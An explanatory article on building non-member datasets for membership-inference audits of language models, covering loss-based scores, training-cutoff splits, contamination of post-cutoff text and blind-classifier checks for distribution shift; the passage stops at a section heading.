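# Non-member datasets for auditing language models: text from after the training cutoff, user-written text and synthetic text

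## What is a non-member dataset, and what must it satisfy?

A non-member dataset is a collection of texts that were not in a particular language model's training data. When auditors suspect that some other text was in the training data, they compare the model's behaviour on that text with its baseline behaviour on the non-members, and draw a conclusion from the difference. The reliability of that conclusion depends heavily on where the non-members came from.

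A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Training adjusts the model to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next in the training data. Large models are trained on trillions of tokens, and developers seldom disclose what the data contains. A text in the training data is a *member*, and any other text is a *non-member*. *Membership inference* means deciding from the model's behaviour whether a given text was a member. Researchers often call a method for doing this an "attack" because the field grew out of privacy research.

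Copyright is one reason to ask whether a text was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) points to lawsuits such as the *New York Times* case against OpenAI, where a rights holder may have to persuade a judge that a developer used its work. Privacy is an older reason. If an outsider can tell that a patient's record was in the training data, the model has leaked something about the patient. A third reason is benchmark contamination, since a model's score on a test means little if its training data included the questions. *Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the field and found that early work was mostly about privacy, while later studies increasingly concerned copyright and contamination.

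### Why a low loss is not enough

The obvious thing to look at is the model's *loss* on the text, which measures how improbable the model made it. For a text of n tokens,

loss = −(1/n) × the sum of log p(token | the tokens before it).

A loss of 3.0 means that the model typically gave the actual next token a probability of about 1 in 20; a loss of 2.6 means about 1 in 13. Training lowers the loss on members, so a low loss is some evidence of membership. The rule "call it a member if the loss is below a threshold" is usually credited to *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017), which showed that overfitting, where a model does better on its training data than on new data, is enough for membership inference to work.

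Some texts would be more predictable than others even if none of them had been in the training data. A standard disclaimer gets a low loss whether or not that particular copy was in the training data, and a poem full of invented names may keep a high loss even if it was.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, ran into this with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They generated 200,000 passages and ranked them by perplexity (the exponential of the loss), hoping that the most probable ones would be copies of training text. Many were not, because GPT-2 also gave high probability to passages that counted from 1 to 100 or kept repeating "I love you". They inspected 100 passages from the top of the ranking and found that 9 were memorised text. When they generated the passages a second way, they found 3.

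Image models show the same weakness. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier on half of a standard set of 50,000 pictures, then examined the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss. Only 48% of these were members, slightly below the 50% expected by chance, so low loss was practically useless as evidence that a picture had been in the training data. The 1% with the highest loss were all non-members, so high loss was good evidence that a picture had been absent.

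Ideally, an auditor would compare the model with a second model trained identically except without the one text in question. If the second model's loss on the text were just as low, the first model's low loss would not be evidence that it had trained on the text. But nobody outside the company can build this second model for a large commercial model because, as Zhang and colleagues note, outsiders know neither the full training data nor the exact procedure, and the training would cost too much. The auditor instead keeps the model fixed and checks how it behaves on other texts that were not in its training data.

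### Membership scores

Many researchers have tried to find a better *membership score*, the number used to decide whether text was in the training data. The common scores all require the model's token probabilities, which an ordinary chat window doesn't show.

Loss is the simplest of these scores. The zlib score divides the loss by the size of the text after compression with the zlib library. Repetitive text can have a low loss even if it isn't a member, but it also compresses well, so dividing by its small compressed size raises its score and keeps it from being mistaken for a member. When Carlini and colleagues ranked their GPT-2 passages by zlib score instead of loss, the number of memorised passages among 100 rose from 9 to 59 for the first generation method and from 3 to 46 for the second.

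*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) introduced Min-K%, which averages the log-probabilities of only the k% least probable tokens in a text (20% in the paper's experiments). The idea is that a non-member is likely to contain a few words to which the model assigns very low probability, and a member is less likely to.

*Min-K%++* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also accounts for the other tokens that could have come next. Suppose the actual next token had a probability of 0.2. That is high if it was the model's top choice and the remaining probability was spread thinly over many alternatives, but relatively low if another token had 0.7. Min-K% treats the two cases alike. Min-K%++ takes the token's log-probability, subtracts the average log-probability at that position, divides by the standard deviation, and then averages the lowest k% of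 these scores.

The last common approach uses a *reference model*, a second model that was not trained on the text. The score is the audited model's loss minus the reference model's loss. If the text is merely easy to predict, both losses are low and the difference is close to zero.

New scores keep appearing, including those proposed in *Gap-K%* (2026) and *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026), which both still have Min-K% and Min-K%++ among their baselines. Even a well-corrected score needs a comparison set, because it can't be interpreted without knowing what values it takes on non-members. The corrections for how hard a text is are also rough. Compressed size captures little besides repetition. A reference model should be trained on the same kind of data as the audited model but not on the same texts, and Duan, Suri and colleagues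 (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, found this hard to arrange when every developer collects the same web. Most of the reference models they tried performed poorly.

### From a score to an accusation

The auditor picks a score threshold and labels every text on one side of it a member. The *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of non-members wrongly labelled members. The *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of members correctly labelled members. The *AUC* summarizes performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that a random member gets a more member-like score than a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

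A test can be useless despite a good average score such as the AUC, so researchers also report the TPR at a low, fixed FPR. This second figure is the one that matters for an accusation of copyright infringement. On the image classifier described above, the loss rule was right 60% of the time on an even mix of members and non-members, but it caught no members when Carlini and colleagues set the threshold for an FPR of 0.1%.

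The FPR is the fraction of non-members that a test wrongly flags as members, so a poor choice of non-members makes the estimate wrong. Suppose an auditor computes a model's loss on a large set of non-members and finds that the losses follow a normal distribution with mean 3.0 and standard deviation 0.5. Flagging texts with a loss below 1.84, which is 2.32 standard deviations below the mean, gives an FPR of 1%. The auditor then applies this threshold to 1,000 suspect texts. None of them was in the training data, but their topics are easier to predict, so their losses average 2.6 with the same spread. For these texts, the threshold is only (2.6 − 1.84) / 0.5 = 1.52 standard deviations below the mean, which gives an FPR of about 6.4%. The auditor expects 10 false positives but gets about 64.

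The auditor could not detect this mistake from the figures. The AUC between the two sets would be about 0.71 even though the model had trained on neither. The opposite error is also possible. If the suspect texts were harder than the non-members and averaged 3.4, only about one in 1,000 of those the model had not trained on would fall below the threshold, but the test would also miss many real members.

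*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) produced almost exactly this situation with real text, using Pythia, a family of open models, and the Pile, the public collection of text Pythia was trained on. The Pile's makers kept its validation set out of training. The researchers took Wikipedia passages from that set as the suspects and compared them with Wikipedia pages from after 2023. Both groups were non-members, yet Min-K% separated them with an AUC of 0.7. When the researchers compared Wikipedia passages from the Pile's training and validation sets, where only membership differed, the AUC was close to 0.5. *Excess Separability* (2026), a work on benchmark contamination, concludes more generally that reported success at membership inference on language models is largely an artefact of how researchers built the member and non-member sets.

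The real signal is tiny, which is part of the problem. On Wikipedia passages, Duan and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.516 for the loss of the largest Pythia model they tested. With the spread assumed in the example, that corresponds to members having a loss about 0.03 lower than comparable non-members, whereas the easier topics lowered the loss by 0.4. More powerful methods help only to a limited extent. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 reference models and still stayed below an AUC of 0.7 under ordinary training conditions.

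Shi and colleagues used a threshold of this kind to test whether GPT-3 was trained on particular books. To set it, they took member passages from 50 books that ChatGPT had demonstrably memorised and non-member passages from 50 books first published in 2023. They then applied it to 100 copyrighted books from the Books3 collection. In nearly 90% of these books, it classified more than half of the passages as training data. GPT-3 may well have been trained on them, but the threshold alone cannot separate the effect of training from the effect of a book's age.

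### Pooling many texts

Because a single text gives so little signal, Maini and colleagues proposed *dataset inference* for language models, which pools the scores of many texts to decide whether a whole collection was in the training data. The auditor compares this collection, the *suspect set*, with a *held-out set* of non-members that should come from the same distribution. For example, the suspect set could be a novelist's published chapters and the held-out set the novelist's unpublished drafts.

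The procedure splits each set in two. On one half, it computes many membership scores for every text and fits a linear model to learn which scores help distinguish suspect texts from held-out texts. On the other half, it applies that model and runs a t-test on the results. With training and validation data from the Pile, the test separated the two in every subset (p below 0.1), and 1,000 passages were enough. When both sets came from the validation data, p stayed above 0.5, as it should.

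Pooling averages out random differences between individual texts, but it doesn't remove a systematic difference between the sets. In the worked example, with 1,000 texts in each set, the gap of 0.4 in average loss is about 18 standard errors. In a t-test, that would look like overwhelming evidence for a false finding, and a larger sample would make the evidence look even stronger.

### What a privacy audit estimates

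Privacy auditors use the same error rates for another purpose. *Differential privacy* is a mathematical guarantee about a procedure that uses people's data, here the training of a model. It limits how much any one person's data can change the probability of any outcome. The US standards institute NIST describes it as a way to quantify the risk to people whose information is in a dataset. The limit is set by the parameter epsilon (ε), so that adding or removing one person's data can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance called delta. At ε = 0, nobody's data makes any difference. At ε = 1, an outcome can become up to 2.7 times as likely, and at ε = 4, about 55 times.

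The proof that comes with such a training procedure gives an upper bound on epsilon. A privacy audit attacks the trained model and gives a lower bound, as Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, explain. An attack with a given TPR and FPR shows that

ε ≥ ln(TPR / FPR),

once the auditor has allowed for sampling error in both rates. In their own audit of an image classifier, they tossed a coin for each of a number of examples to decide whether it went into the training data. The audit showed that epsilon was at least 1.8, where the proof promised at most 4. A lower bound above the promised maximum would have meant an error in the proof or in the code.

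Unsuitable non-members can inflate the estimate that the formula gives. If the auditor in the worked example took the 64 accusations in 1,000 as a TPR of 6.4%, with the supposed FPR of 1%, the estimate would be ln 6.4, or about 1.86. That is as large as the leak in the image classifier, even though these texts were never in the training data. In *Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining*, Yang, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) study audits of finished models, where the auditor has to use whatever non-members exist. They treat a shared distribution of members and non-members as the basic assumption behind the comparison, and show on image and language data that an audit can substantially overestimate the leak when the two distributions differ.

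### Two requirements that pull against each other

A non-member set therefore has to satisfy two requirements. Its texts must be known to be absent from the training data, and they must resemble the members in all other respects. Any systematic difference between the two sets, other than training itself, is a *distribution shift*. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) report in *OLMo-Detect* that the non-members in existing benchmarks match the members poorly and have not been rigorously checked against the training data. They could make that check themselves because they worked with OLMo 2, whose training data is public, and had a tool that searches the data for matching word sequences.

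If some of the supposed non-members were in the training data, the error tends to favour the developer. For example, if 2% of the set was in the training data, and the model memorised those texts so thoroughly that they have the lowest losses in the set, a threshold that flags 1% of the set will flag only half of them. A suspect text that the model has memorised equally well then has only an even chance of being flagged.

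A document that is absent from the training set can still share much of its wording with the documents in it. Duan and colleagues took passages from the Pile's test set, which its makers had cleared of documents that were also in the training set, and measured what share of their seven-word sequences occurred in the training data. The average was 32.5% for Wikipedia and 76.9% for code from GitHub. An auditor could discard the passages with the most overlap to be surer that the rest were new. However, the remaining passages would be unusual, and non-members with little overlap turned out to be easier to tell from members.

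Every common way to guarantee that a text was absent from the training data also makes it differ from the texts being audited. A text from after the *training cutoff*, the date after which the developer says it collected no training data, should not be a member, but it is about newer events and people. Web crawlers could not reach private messages, but people write differently when they are not writing for publication. A passage newly generated by another language model has that model's characteristic phrasing. The best match for a suspect newspaper article would be other articles from the same paper in the same year, but a developer is likely to have collected those along with it.

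Random assignment is the only way to get both properties at once. If someone decides at random, before training, which texts to include, the included and excluded texts differ only by chance. Meeus and colleagues point out that researchers traditionally tested membership inference this way, on small models that they trained themselves. An auditor of a finished commercial model can't do this because the training texts have already been chosen. In most of the recent studies that Meeus and colleagues surveyed, researchers instead collected texts after the model's release, typically treating older pages as likely members and pages from after the cutoff as non-members.

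## Can text published after a training cutoff be trusted as unseen?

No model can train on a sentence before someone writes it. This makes text from after the training cutoff useful to auditors, who usually cannot inspect the training data but can look up a date. In the best cases, such text is almost certainly unseen. For example, earlier researchers had used a technique that searches for an unusual prompt that will make a model output a given sentence, and had treated its success with a famous hockey quotation as a sign that the model had memorised the quotation. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested this technique by running the same search on Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, with a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals. The search succeeded again, so its success with the hockey quotation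 was not evidence of memorisation.

Auditors can rarely be this sure that text published after the cutoff is unseen. They need hundreds or thousands of passages, the developer's stated cutoff may be vague, and new documents often contain old sentences.

### Building a cutoff split

The best-known example is WikiMIA, the benchmark that Shi and colleagues published alongside Min-K%. For non-members, they used Wikipedia's API to collect event pages created after 1 January 2023. For members, they took event pages from before 2017, reasoning that developers routinely train on Wikipedia and that any copy they used would include pages that old. They dropped pages that were mostly lists or timelines. Few events from 2023 had pages yet, so they found only 394 non-members, which they paired with 394 members. They then cut the passages to fixed lengths, from 32 to 256 words.

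The restriction to events matters because a page created in 2023 about a medieval castle might repeat information from older websites, whereas nobody could have reported the result of a 2023 election in 2022. Shi and colleagues argued that this timing "ensures that non-member data is indeed unseen".

Other datasets apply the same method to different kinds of text. BookMIA contains 100 passages of 512 words from each of the books that Shi and colleagues used to set their threshold for GPT-3. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) introduced PatentMIA, a dataset of Chinese-language patents. StackMIA uses posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange.

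| Benchmark | Text | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Wikipedia event pages | before 2017 | 2023 onwards |
| BookMIA | books | older books that ChatGPT had memorised | first published in 2023 |
| StackMIA | Stack Exchange | before 2017 | 2023 onwards |
| PatentMIA | Google Patents | before 2023 | 2024 onwards |
| WikiMIA-24 | Wikipedia event pages | before 2017 | 2024 onwards |
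| WikiMIA-25 | Wikipedia event pages | January 2015 to December 2016 | March to September 2025 |

In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi and colleagues fault benchmarks including WikiMIA, StackMIA, PatentMIA and WikiMIA-24 for relying only on publication dates, without checking that their non-members were unseen.

### Why the sets expire

A cutoff split only works for models whose training data ends between the dates of its older and newer texts. In *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, Yi and Li (2026) say that WikiMIA applies to models released between 2017 and 2023. A newer model has probably trained on the 2023 pages too. If so, both halves of the benchmark are members, and even a perfect membership test would get an AUC of 0.5. Someone unaware of this could conclude that the test was weak.

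Researchers can keep using old weights of open models with old benchmarks, but companies withdraw their older commercial models, and the replacements have later cutoffs. Yi and Li had this problem with WikiMIA-24, whose data runs to March 2024. The oldest Gemini model that Google still offered, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had a knowledge cutoff of June 2024, so its training data probably included the supposed non-members.

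WikiMIA-25 was built as a replacement, with 759 pairs of members and non-members at 32 words, 875 at 64 words and 529 at 128 words. It has been used to test recent models including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Its non-members, too, can no longer be assumed unseen once models have later training cutoffs.

Each refresh also makes the comparison worse. The non-members get newer, but the members still come from the same period because their age makes it likely that every model trained on them. The gap between the two groups is about six years in WikiMIA and more than eight in WikiMIA-25, which gives topics and writing conventions more time to drift apart.

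### What a stated cutoff covers

A developer's stated cutoff is usually a single month, and it can mean different things. Anthropic's documentation gives two dates for its Claude models. A model's knowledge is most extensive up to the "reliable knowledge cutoff", and its training data ends at the later "training data cutoff". For Claude Haiku 4.5, these were February and July 2025. The non-members in WikiMIA-25 start in March 2025. Going by the first date, Haiku 4.5 was trained on none of them, but going by the second, it may have been trained on those from the first few months. An auditor should always use the later date if the developer publishes one.

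The cutoff can also change while the product name stays the same. In January 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT and announced that its training data now ran to June 2024 instead of November 2023. News articles from spring 2024 were suitable non-members for GPT-4o only before the update. Auditors therefore have to record which version of a model they tested and on what day.

Training also has several stages, and a cutoff for the first may not apply to the others. Shi and colleagues describe three stages for OLMo 2. Pre-training used web pages, code, academic papers and Wikipedia. Mid-training added Stack Exchange, instruction data and curated mathematics. Post-training used example conversations, preference data and problems with checkable answers. Developers often collect material for the last stage long after the main web crawl, so a recent news story can enter the training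 data through a conversation about it.

Even within one stage, data from different sources can end at different times. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) defined a source's *effective cutoff* as the date up to which a model reflects that source. They estimated it for Wikipedia by checking which of several successive versions of the same pages the model predicted best. The effective cutoff often differed from the stated one, and they found two reasons in open training sets. New releases of Common Crawl, the public web archive that many developers use, contain many old pages. Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, can also miss near-identical versions of a page, leaving several old versions alongside the newest one.

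If a model's effective cutoff is earlier than the stated one, text from after the stated date is still new to the model and can serve as non-member data. The members become less certain, because an article from the month before the stated cutoff may never have reached the training data. Counting it as a member would make a membership test look worse than it is. Leaving out the months on both sides of the cutoff makes membership status more certain in both groups, but it also increases the difference in age between them.

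### New pages with old sentences

The date of a text can mislead even an auditor who knows the model's exact cutoff. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) give a well-documented example in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. They were studying extraction, in which researchers give a model the start of a training passage and see whether it produces the rest. They gave OLMo 2 the first 50 tokens of a Wikipedia page and measured how likely it was to produce the next 50, allowing for small differences. They also needed a *negative control*, in which they would run the same procedure on text the model had not trained on and should find nothing.

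OLMo 2's copy of Wikipedia ends in December 2023. The researchers went through Wikipedia's log of new pages from February 2026 back to January 2024 and drew 100,000 sufficiently long pages at random. They reduced these to 30,000 and removed redirects and disambiguation pages. They then checked each remaining page's oldest revision to confirm that it dated from 2024 or later. After dropping pages with little text, they kept 10,000 and used 5,000 in the experiments.

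Despite all this, five of the 5,000 passages came out as extractable from at least one of the three OLMo 2 models they tested. The researchers traced all five to older text:

- A page from 2025 about a provincial board in the Philippines used a template that appears on about 80 similar pages, most of them from 2020.
- A page from January 2026 about submissions to the 98th Academy Awards opened with wording that Wikipedia had used for earlier ceremonies since at least 2012.
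- A page from January 2024 described a 2015 truck race in the stock phrases of hundreds of other race articles.
- A page from December 2025 about Batman in popular culture contained text that had been on fan sites since 2019, along with an old quotation from the *Guardian*.
- A page from September 2024 about a Norwegian constituency shared its opening with the pages for the country's other constituencies, which began to appear in 2021.

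WikiMIA's restriction to new events would have excluded the truck race, which took place long before the cutoff. It would not necessarily have excluded the Academy Awards page, because that ceremony was a new event, although the sentences introducing it were old. Standard wording tends to come at the start of a page, which is the part that benchmarks keep when they cut pages to their first 32 or 64 words.

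Wikipedia's public revision history makes its text easier to date than text on most other websites. But Cooper, Lemley and colleagues warn that an editor can re-create a page that someone deleted years ago, which gives the old text a new creation date. On most other websites, an outsider sees only the date the publisher chose to display, which may be the date of the latest edit or a repost.

Even a few contaminated texts can greatly affect an audit's results when the auditor sets a strict threshold. In a Wikipedia experiment with OLMo 2, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared 5,000 members with 5,000 passages from 2024 pages. They scored each passage by the probability that the model would continue it word for word. In the strictest version of their test, they counted a member as memorised only if it scored higher than every non-member. On close inspection, 12 of the non-members turned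 out to contain text from before the cutoff. Removing them lowered the threshold and raised the estimated share of memorised members from 0.44% to 3.06%.

Contamination can also make extraction seem to be less reliable evidence of memorisation than it is. Liu and colleagues (2025) and Morris and colleagues (2025) argued that extraction is unreliable evidence because models can complete text they never trained on. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues object that neither group removed near-duplicates of training data from its supposed non-members. Some of the completions may therefore have been ordinary memorisation.

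### Books from after the cutoff

The same problem is more obvious in books, because authors quote older texts. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues used the first three chapters of *The People's Dictator*, an openly licensed book from 2025, as a negative control for Meta's Llama models. They chose it because it appeared well after the cutoff for Llama 3, but they call it an imperfect control. The book as a whole cannot have been in the training data, but it may quote older texts that were. They would have preferred a public-domain novel that was certainly absent from the training data, but they did not know enough about that data to identify one.

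Text published after the cutoff can quote older text that the model was trained on. To measure how much of *The Hunger Games* Llama 3.1 70B had memorised, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues used Suzanne Collins's later novel *Sunrise on the Reaping* as the comparison. The two books are closely matched, since they share an author, a series and some characters. But the newer one repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's poem "The Raven", which almost certainly appeared many times in Llama's training data.

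The researchers removed passages like this from the comparison book before setting the threshold, but only when they could find the older source on the web. This condition is essential because an auditor who discarded non-members simply for scoring high would lower the threshold and appear to find memorisation whether or not there was any. Using the cleaned comparison, the researchers concluded that the model had memorised 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*.

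The method also depends on an author who is still writing. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues point out that Arthur Conan Doyle will never write another Sherlock Holmes story, so for his work an auditor has to use other recent mysteries instead and disclose the substitution.

An imperfect control is still much better than none. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that fine-tuned commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objected that the figure counts matches as short as five words and that the researchers ran no negative control. Without one, nobody can tell how much of the figure the same procedure would also produce for a book the model had never seen. Cooper wrote the critique after current and prospective plaintiffs asked about using *Alignment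 Whack-a-Mole* in copyright lawsuits.

### Searching the training data

When the training data is public, an auditor can check directly whether a text is in it. Searching for the whole document is not enough, since a small change in formatting would hide a copy. The usual method is to break the text into overlapping sequences of 13 words or tokens and compute

overlap = (number of the text's 13-token sequences that occur in the training data) / (number of 13-token sequences in the text).

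Doing this for trillions of tokens requires an index. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi and colleagues used infini-gram, which sorts every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it. This puts all copies of a sequence next to each other in the index, so the program can find them quickly, like words in a dictionary.

The auditor must then decide how much overlap to tolerate. MIMIR, the benchmark that Duan and colleagues built from the Pile, has a version that allows up to 80%, while Shi and colleagues allowed less than 20%. A text of 200 tokens contains 188 sequences of 13 tokens. A copied run of 49 tokens accounts for 37 of them, so the text would just pass the 20% filter. Under the 80% filter, the copied run could be 162 tokens long. According to Cooper, researchers generally accept a match of 50 tokens as sufficient evidence that a model has memorised a passage. The 20%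 filter therefore excludes any 200-token text with a single copied run that long, while the 80% filter allows runs three times as long. Longer documents can contain longer copied runs and still pass the 20% filter.

The stricter filter worked well where Shi and colleagues could use it. Their non-members had an average overlap of 5.31%, and code had the highest average of any type of text, at 9.31%. But no candidate non-members from arXiv papers or from a collection of mathematical proofs and code passed the filter, so the benchmark covers neither source.

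A text can have low overlap with the training data and still not be new. If someone changes every 13th word of a training text, no 13-word sequence matches and the overlap is zero, but a model trained on the original would still score the altered copy much like a training text. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues therefore count a passage as a non-member only if the training data contains nothing within a chosen number of edits of it, which takes more computation to check. Auditors of commercial models can run neither check. At best, they can search the public web for older copies of their non-members, starting with those that score most like members.

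### Looking for absence in the model's behaviour

Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations*, tried to show that text was absent from a model's training data without searching that data. An ordinary membership test cannot show this, because a weak test may miss text the model was trained on. They demonstrated the problem by training the small model Pythia-410m further on about 6 billion tokens that included several test collections. When they applied dataset inference to five of those collections, it detected only two.

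Shetty and colleagues' own test, PRISM, assumes that documents that are hard for one model to predict are usually hard for others too. Two models that have not trained on a collection should therefore rank its documents in a similar order. If one of them then trains on the collection, its ranking changes, because the documents that were hardest at first become much easier. Shetty and colleagues ranked documents by Min-K%++ and compared the rankings with the Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. On Wikipedia passages that neither model had seen, the rankings from Pythia-410m and the larger Pythia-1b had a correlation of 0.84. The correlation fell to 0.25 after Pythia-410m trained on those passages.

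An auditor who measures a correlation of, say, 0.6 needs to know what it would have been if the audited model had trained on the documents. PRISM estimates this in four steps:

1. Choose a reference model that has certainly not trained on the documents.
2. Make a copy of the reference model and train it on the documents, while also training it to imitate the audited model's token probabilities. This copy stands in for a version of the audited model that has seen the documents.
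3. Compute Δ = (correlation of the audited model with the reference model) − (correlation of the audited model with the copy).
4. Recompute Δ on 10,000 random resamples of the documents. If it is positive in more than about 95% of them, conclude that the audited model did not train on the collection.

PRISM was tested on four Pythia models and eight collections that they had not trained on, and it correctly ruled out training in every case, with p-values of 0.0002 or less. For a version of Pythia-410m that had trained on all eight collections, the p-values ranged from 0.11 to 1, so PRISM did not wrongly rule out training on any of them. When the same model was tested on unseen documents from the eight sources, PRISM correctly ruled out training for seven and was inconclusive for the eighth.

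However, the result depended heavily on the reference model. Those p-values for the trained model came from using Pythia-1b as the reference. Shetty and colleagues also tried two smaller references on four of the collections. With either one, the p-value fell below 0.05 for three of the four, so an auditor using PRISM would have wrongly concluded that the model had not trained on them. The researchers recommend a sufficiently large reference model, but they could check for this kind of error on only one trained model, which they had made by training an existing model further rather than training one from scratch. Their results are therefore weak support for using PRISM to conclude that a large commercial model did not train on a dataset.

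PRISM also needs dates, because the natural choice of reference model is one whose cutoff came before the documents were public. It requires the audited model's token probabilities, and its results became unstable with fewer than 150 documents. Its most important limitation for checking a set of non-members is that it assumes the model trained on either the whole collection or none of it, so it could not be relied on to detect 12 old passages among 5,000 new ones.

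### How much new text is machine-written

A text can pass all of these checks and still not have a human author. Language models now write a substantial share of what appears online, and the share varies a lot by source. Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, calibrated detection tools to flag only 1% of articles from before ChatGPT. The tools then flagged more than 5% of English articles created in August 2024. The marketing firm Graphite (2025), in *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, ran a detector on 65,000 English-language web articles from Common Crawl and classified about half of those from late 2024 onwards as mainly machine-written. The detector wrongly flagged about 4% of articles from before ChatGPT, too few to explain that result.

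In a cutoff split, a sample of general web articles from 2025 may be half machine-written, while the members from 2016 contain almost no such text. The machine-written text can distort the audit even if the model has seen none of the new articles, because such text tends to be easy for models to predict.

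## How can an auditor tell whether the two sets differ for reasons other than training?

An auditor can check for such differences with a *blind classifier*, a program that tries to separate the two sets using only the texts. Because it doesn't use the audited model, its results cannot reflect what the model memorised. If the sets differed only in membership, the classifier would do no better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.5. If it does much better, the texts in the two sets differ systematically, and a membership score may reflect the same difference.

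In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) ran this check on eight published datasets for testing membership inference. On all eight, a simple blind classifier beat the best published result from a method with access to a model.

### Four ways to build one

The simplest blind classifier uses the dates mentioned in a text. Das and colleagues extracted every date from each WikiMIA passage and classified the passage as a member if the latest date was before 2023. Few texts mention specific future dates, so a late date indicates that the text is new. The rule misclassifies new texts that mention only old dates.

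This rule alone had a TPR of 52.3% at an FPR of 5%. If an auditor applied it to 100 members and 100 non-members, it would flag about 52 members and 5 non-members, so about 91% of its flags would be correct. A membership test with that record would look like good evidence of training, even though the rule doesn't use a model.

A *word-count* classifier, also known as a bag-of-words classifier, uses the whole vocabulary but ignores word order. Meeus and colleagues built theirs as follows:

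1. Put 80% of the labelled texts in a training set and keep the other 20% for testing.
2. List the words that occur in at least 5% of the training texts, and count how often each text uses them.
3. Fit a random forest, in this case 500 small decision trees that each ask at most two questions about a text's word counts and then vote.
4. Classify the remaining 20% of the texts and compute the AUC, then average over five runs.

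Another method looks for rare phrases that distinguish members from non-members, and it suits audits with a strict threshold. For every sequence of one to five words, Das and colleagues computed the share of members and the share of non-members that contained it. They picked the sequence with the highest ratio of member share to non-member share, then repeated this to collect more. The method labels a new text a member if it contains any of the chosen sequences. Most texts contain none, so it flags few, but those flags can be very accurate.

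An auditor can also train a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to tell the sets apart. This is more sensitive than counting words because a transformer can also use word order and sentence structure. It should start from random weights, because a ready-made language model may have trained on some of the members and would then not be blind. Training it takes many labelled texts, however, and benchmarks like WikiMIA have only a few hundred.

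Any classifier that learns from labelled texts has to be tested on texts it wasn't trained on. With thousands of different words in the collection, some combinations will always occur only in the members used for training, and the classifier can learn these even if the texts were divided into members and non-members at random.

Related texts also have to stay on the same side of the split. BookMIA takes many passages from each book, so a random split puts passages from the same novel in both the training and test sets. The classifier can then learn a character's name from some passages and recognise the book in others, without learning how older books differ from newer ones in general. When Das and colleagues kept each author on one side of the split, their AUC on BookMIA fell from 0.914 to 0.803. That is still far above chance, so the two groups of books do differ.

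### What the classifiers found

Three of the results from Das and colleagues show how large the problem is:

| Dataset | Measure | Best attack using a model | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Project Gutenberg books | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |

This does not prove that the attacks detected no memorisation. It means that nobody can tell from these datasets whether they did.

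Meeus and colleagues reached the same conclusion independently. They applied their word-count classifier to six datasets for which researchers had collected non-members after a model's release. The AUC was about 0.99 on WikiMIA, 0.94 on BookMIA and 0.997 on complete Gutenberg books. It was lower on arXiv papers (0.69), Stack Exchange posts (0.61) and a set of arXiv abstracts (0.60).

They also checked which words the classifier relied on. For WikiMIA these were mostly years, as one would expect from pages about events. Years also helped it tell older arXiv papers from newer ones, because citations include them. Abstracts rarely contain years, but newer ones used words such as "training" and "github" more often. The two sets of books in BookMIA differed in their use of contractions such as "didn't".

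The Gutenberg result is more surprising because the dataset's makers had tried to remove the effect of age. Both sets contained only books first published between 1850 and 1910. Project Gutenberg, a free online library of mostly old books, added the members before February 2019 and the non-members afterwards. Over that time, it changed the standard text it adds to each book. For example, the link to a book's web version came to end in ".html" instead of ".htm". Das and colleagues needed only the first 1,000 characters of each book to get the result in the table.

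When Meeus and colleagues cut the first and last 10% of every book to remove the added text, the AUC was still 0.889. Books added to the library later contained fewer old spellings, such as "mediæval", and fewer racial slurs, apparently because volunteers had digitised a different selection of books or edited them differently.

Cleaning can also introduce a difference between sets that were originally comparable. Meeus and colleagues found almost no difference between the Pile's own training and test data, with word-count AUCs between 0.48 and 0.55 on seven types of text. The AUC was 0.78 for biomedical papers and 0.86 for GitHub code in a version of MIMIR that excluded every non-member sharing more than 20% of its seven-word sequences with the training data. Duan and colleagues found that the same filter raised the AUC of Min-K%, a membership score, from 0.512 to 0.792 on the biomedical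 papers.

### Whether membership scores respond to the difference

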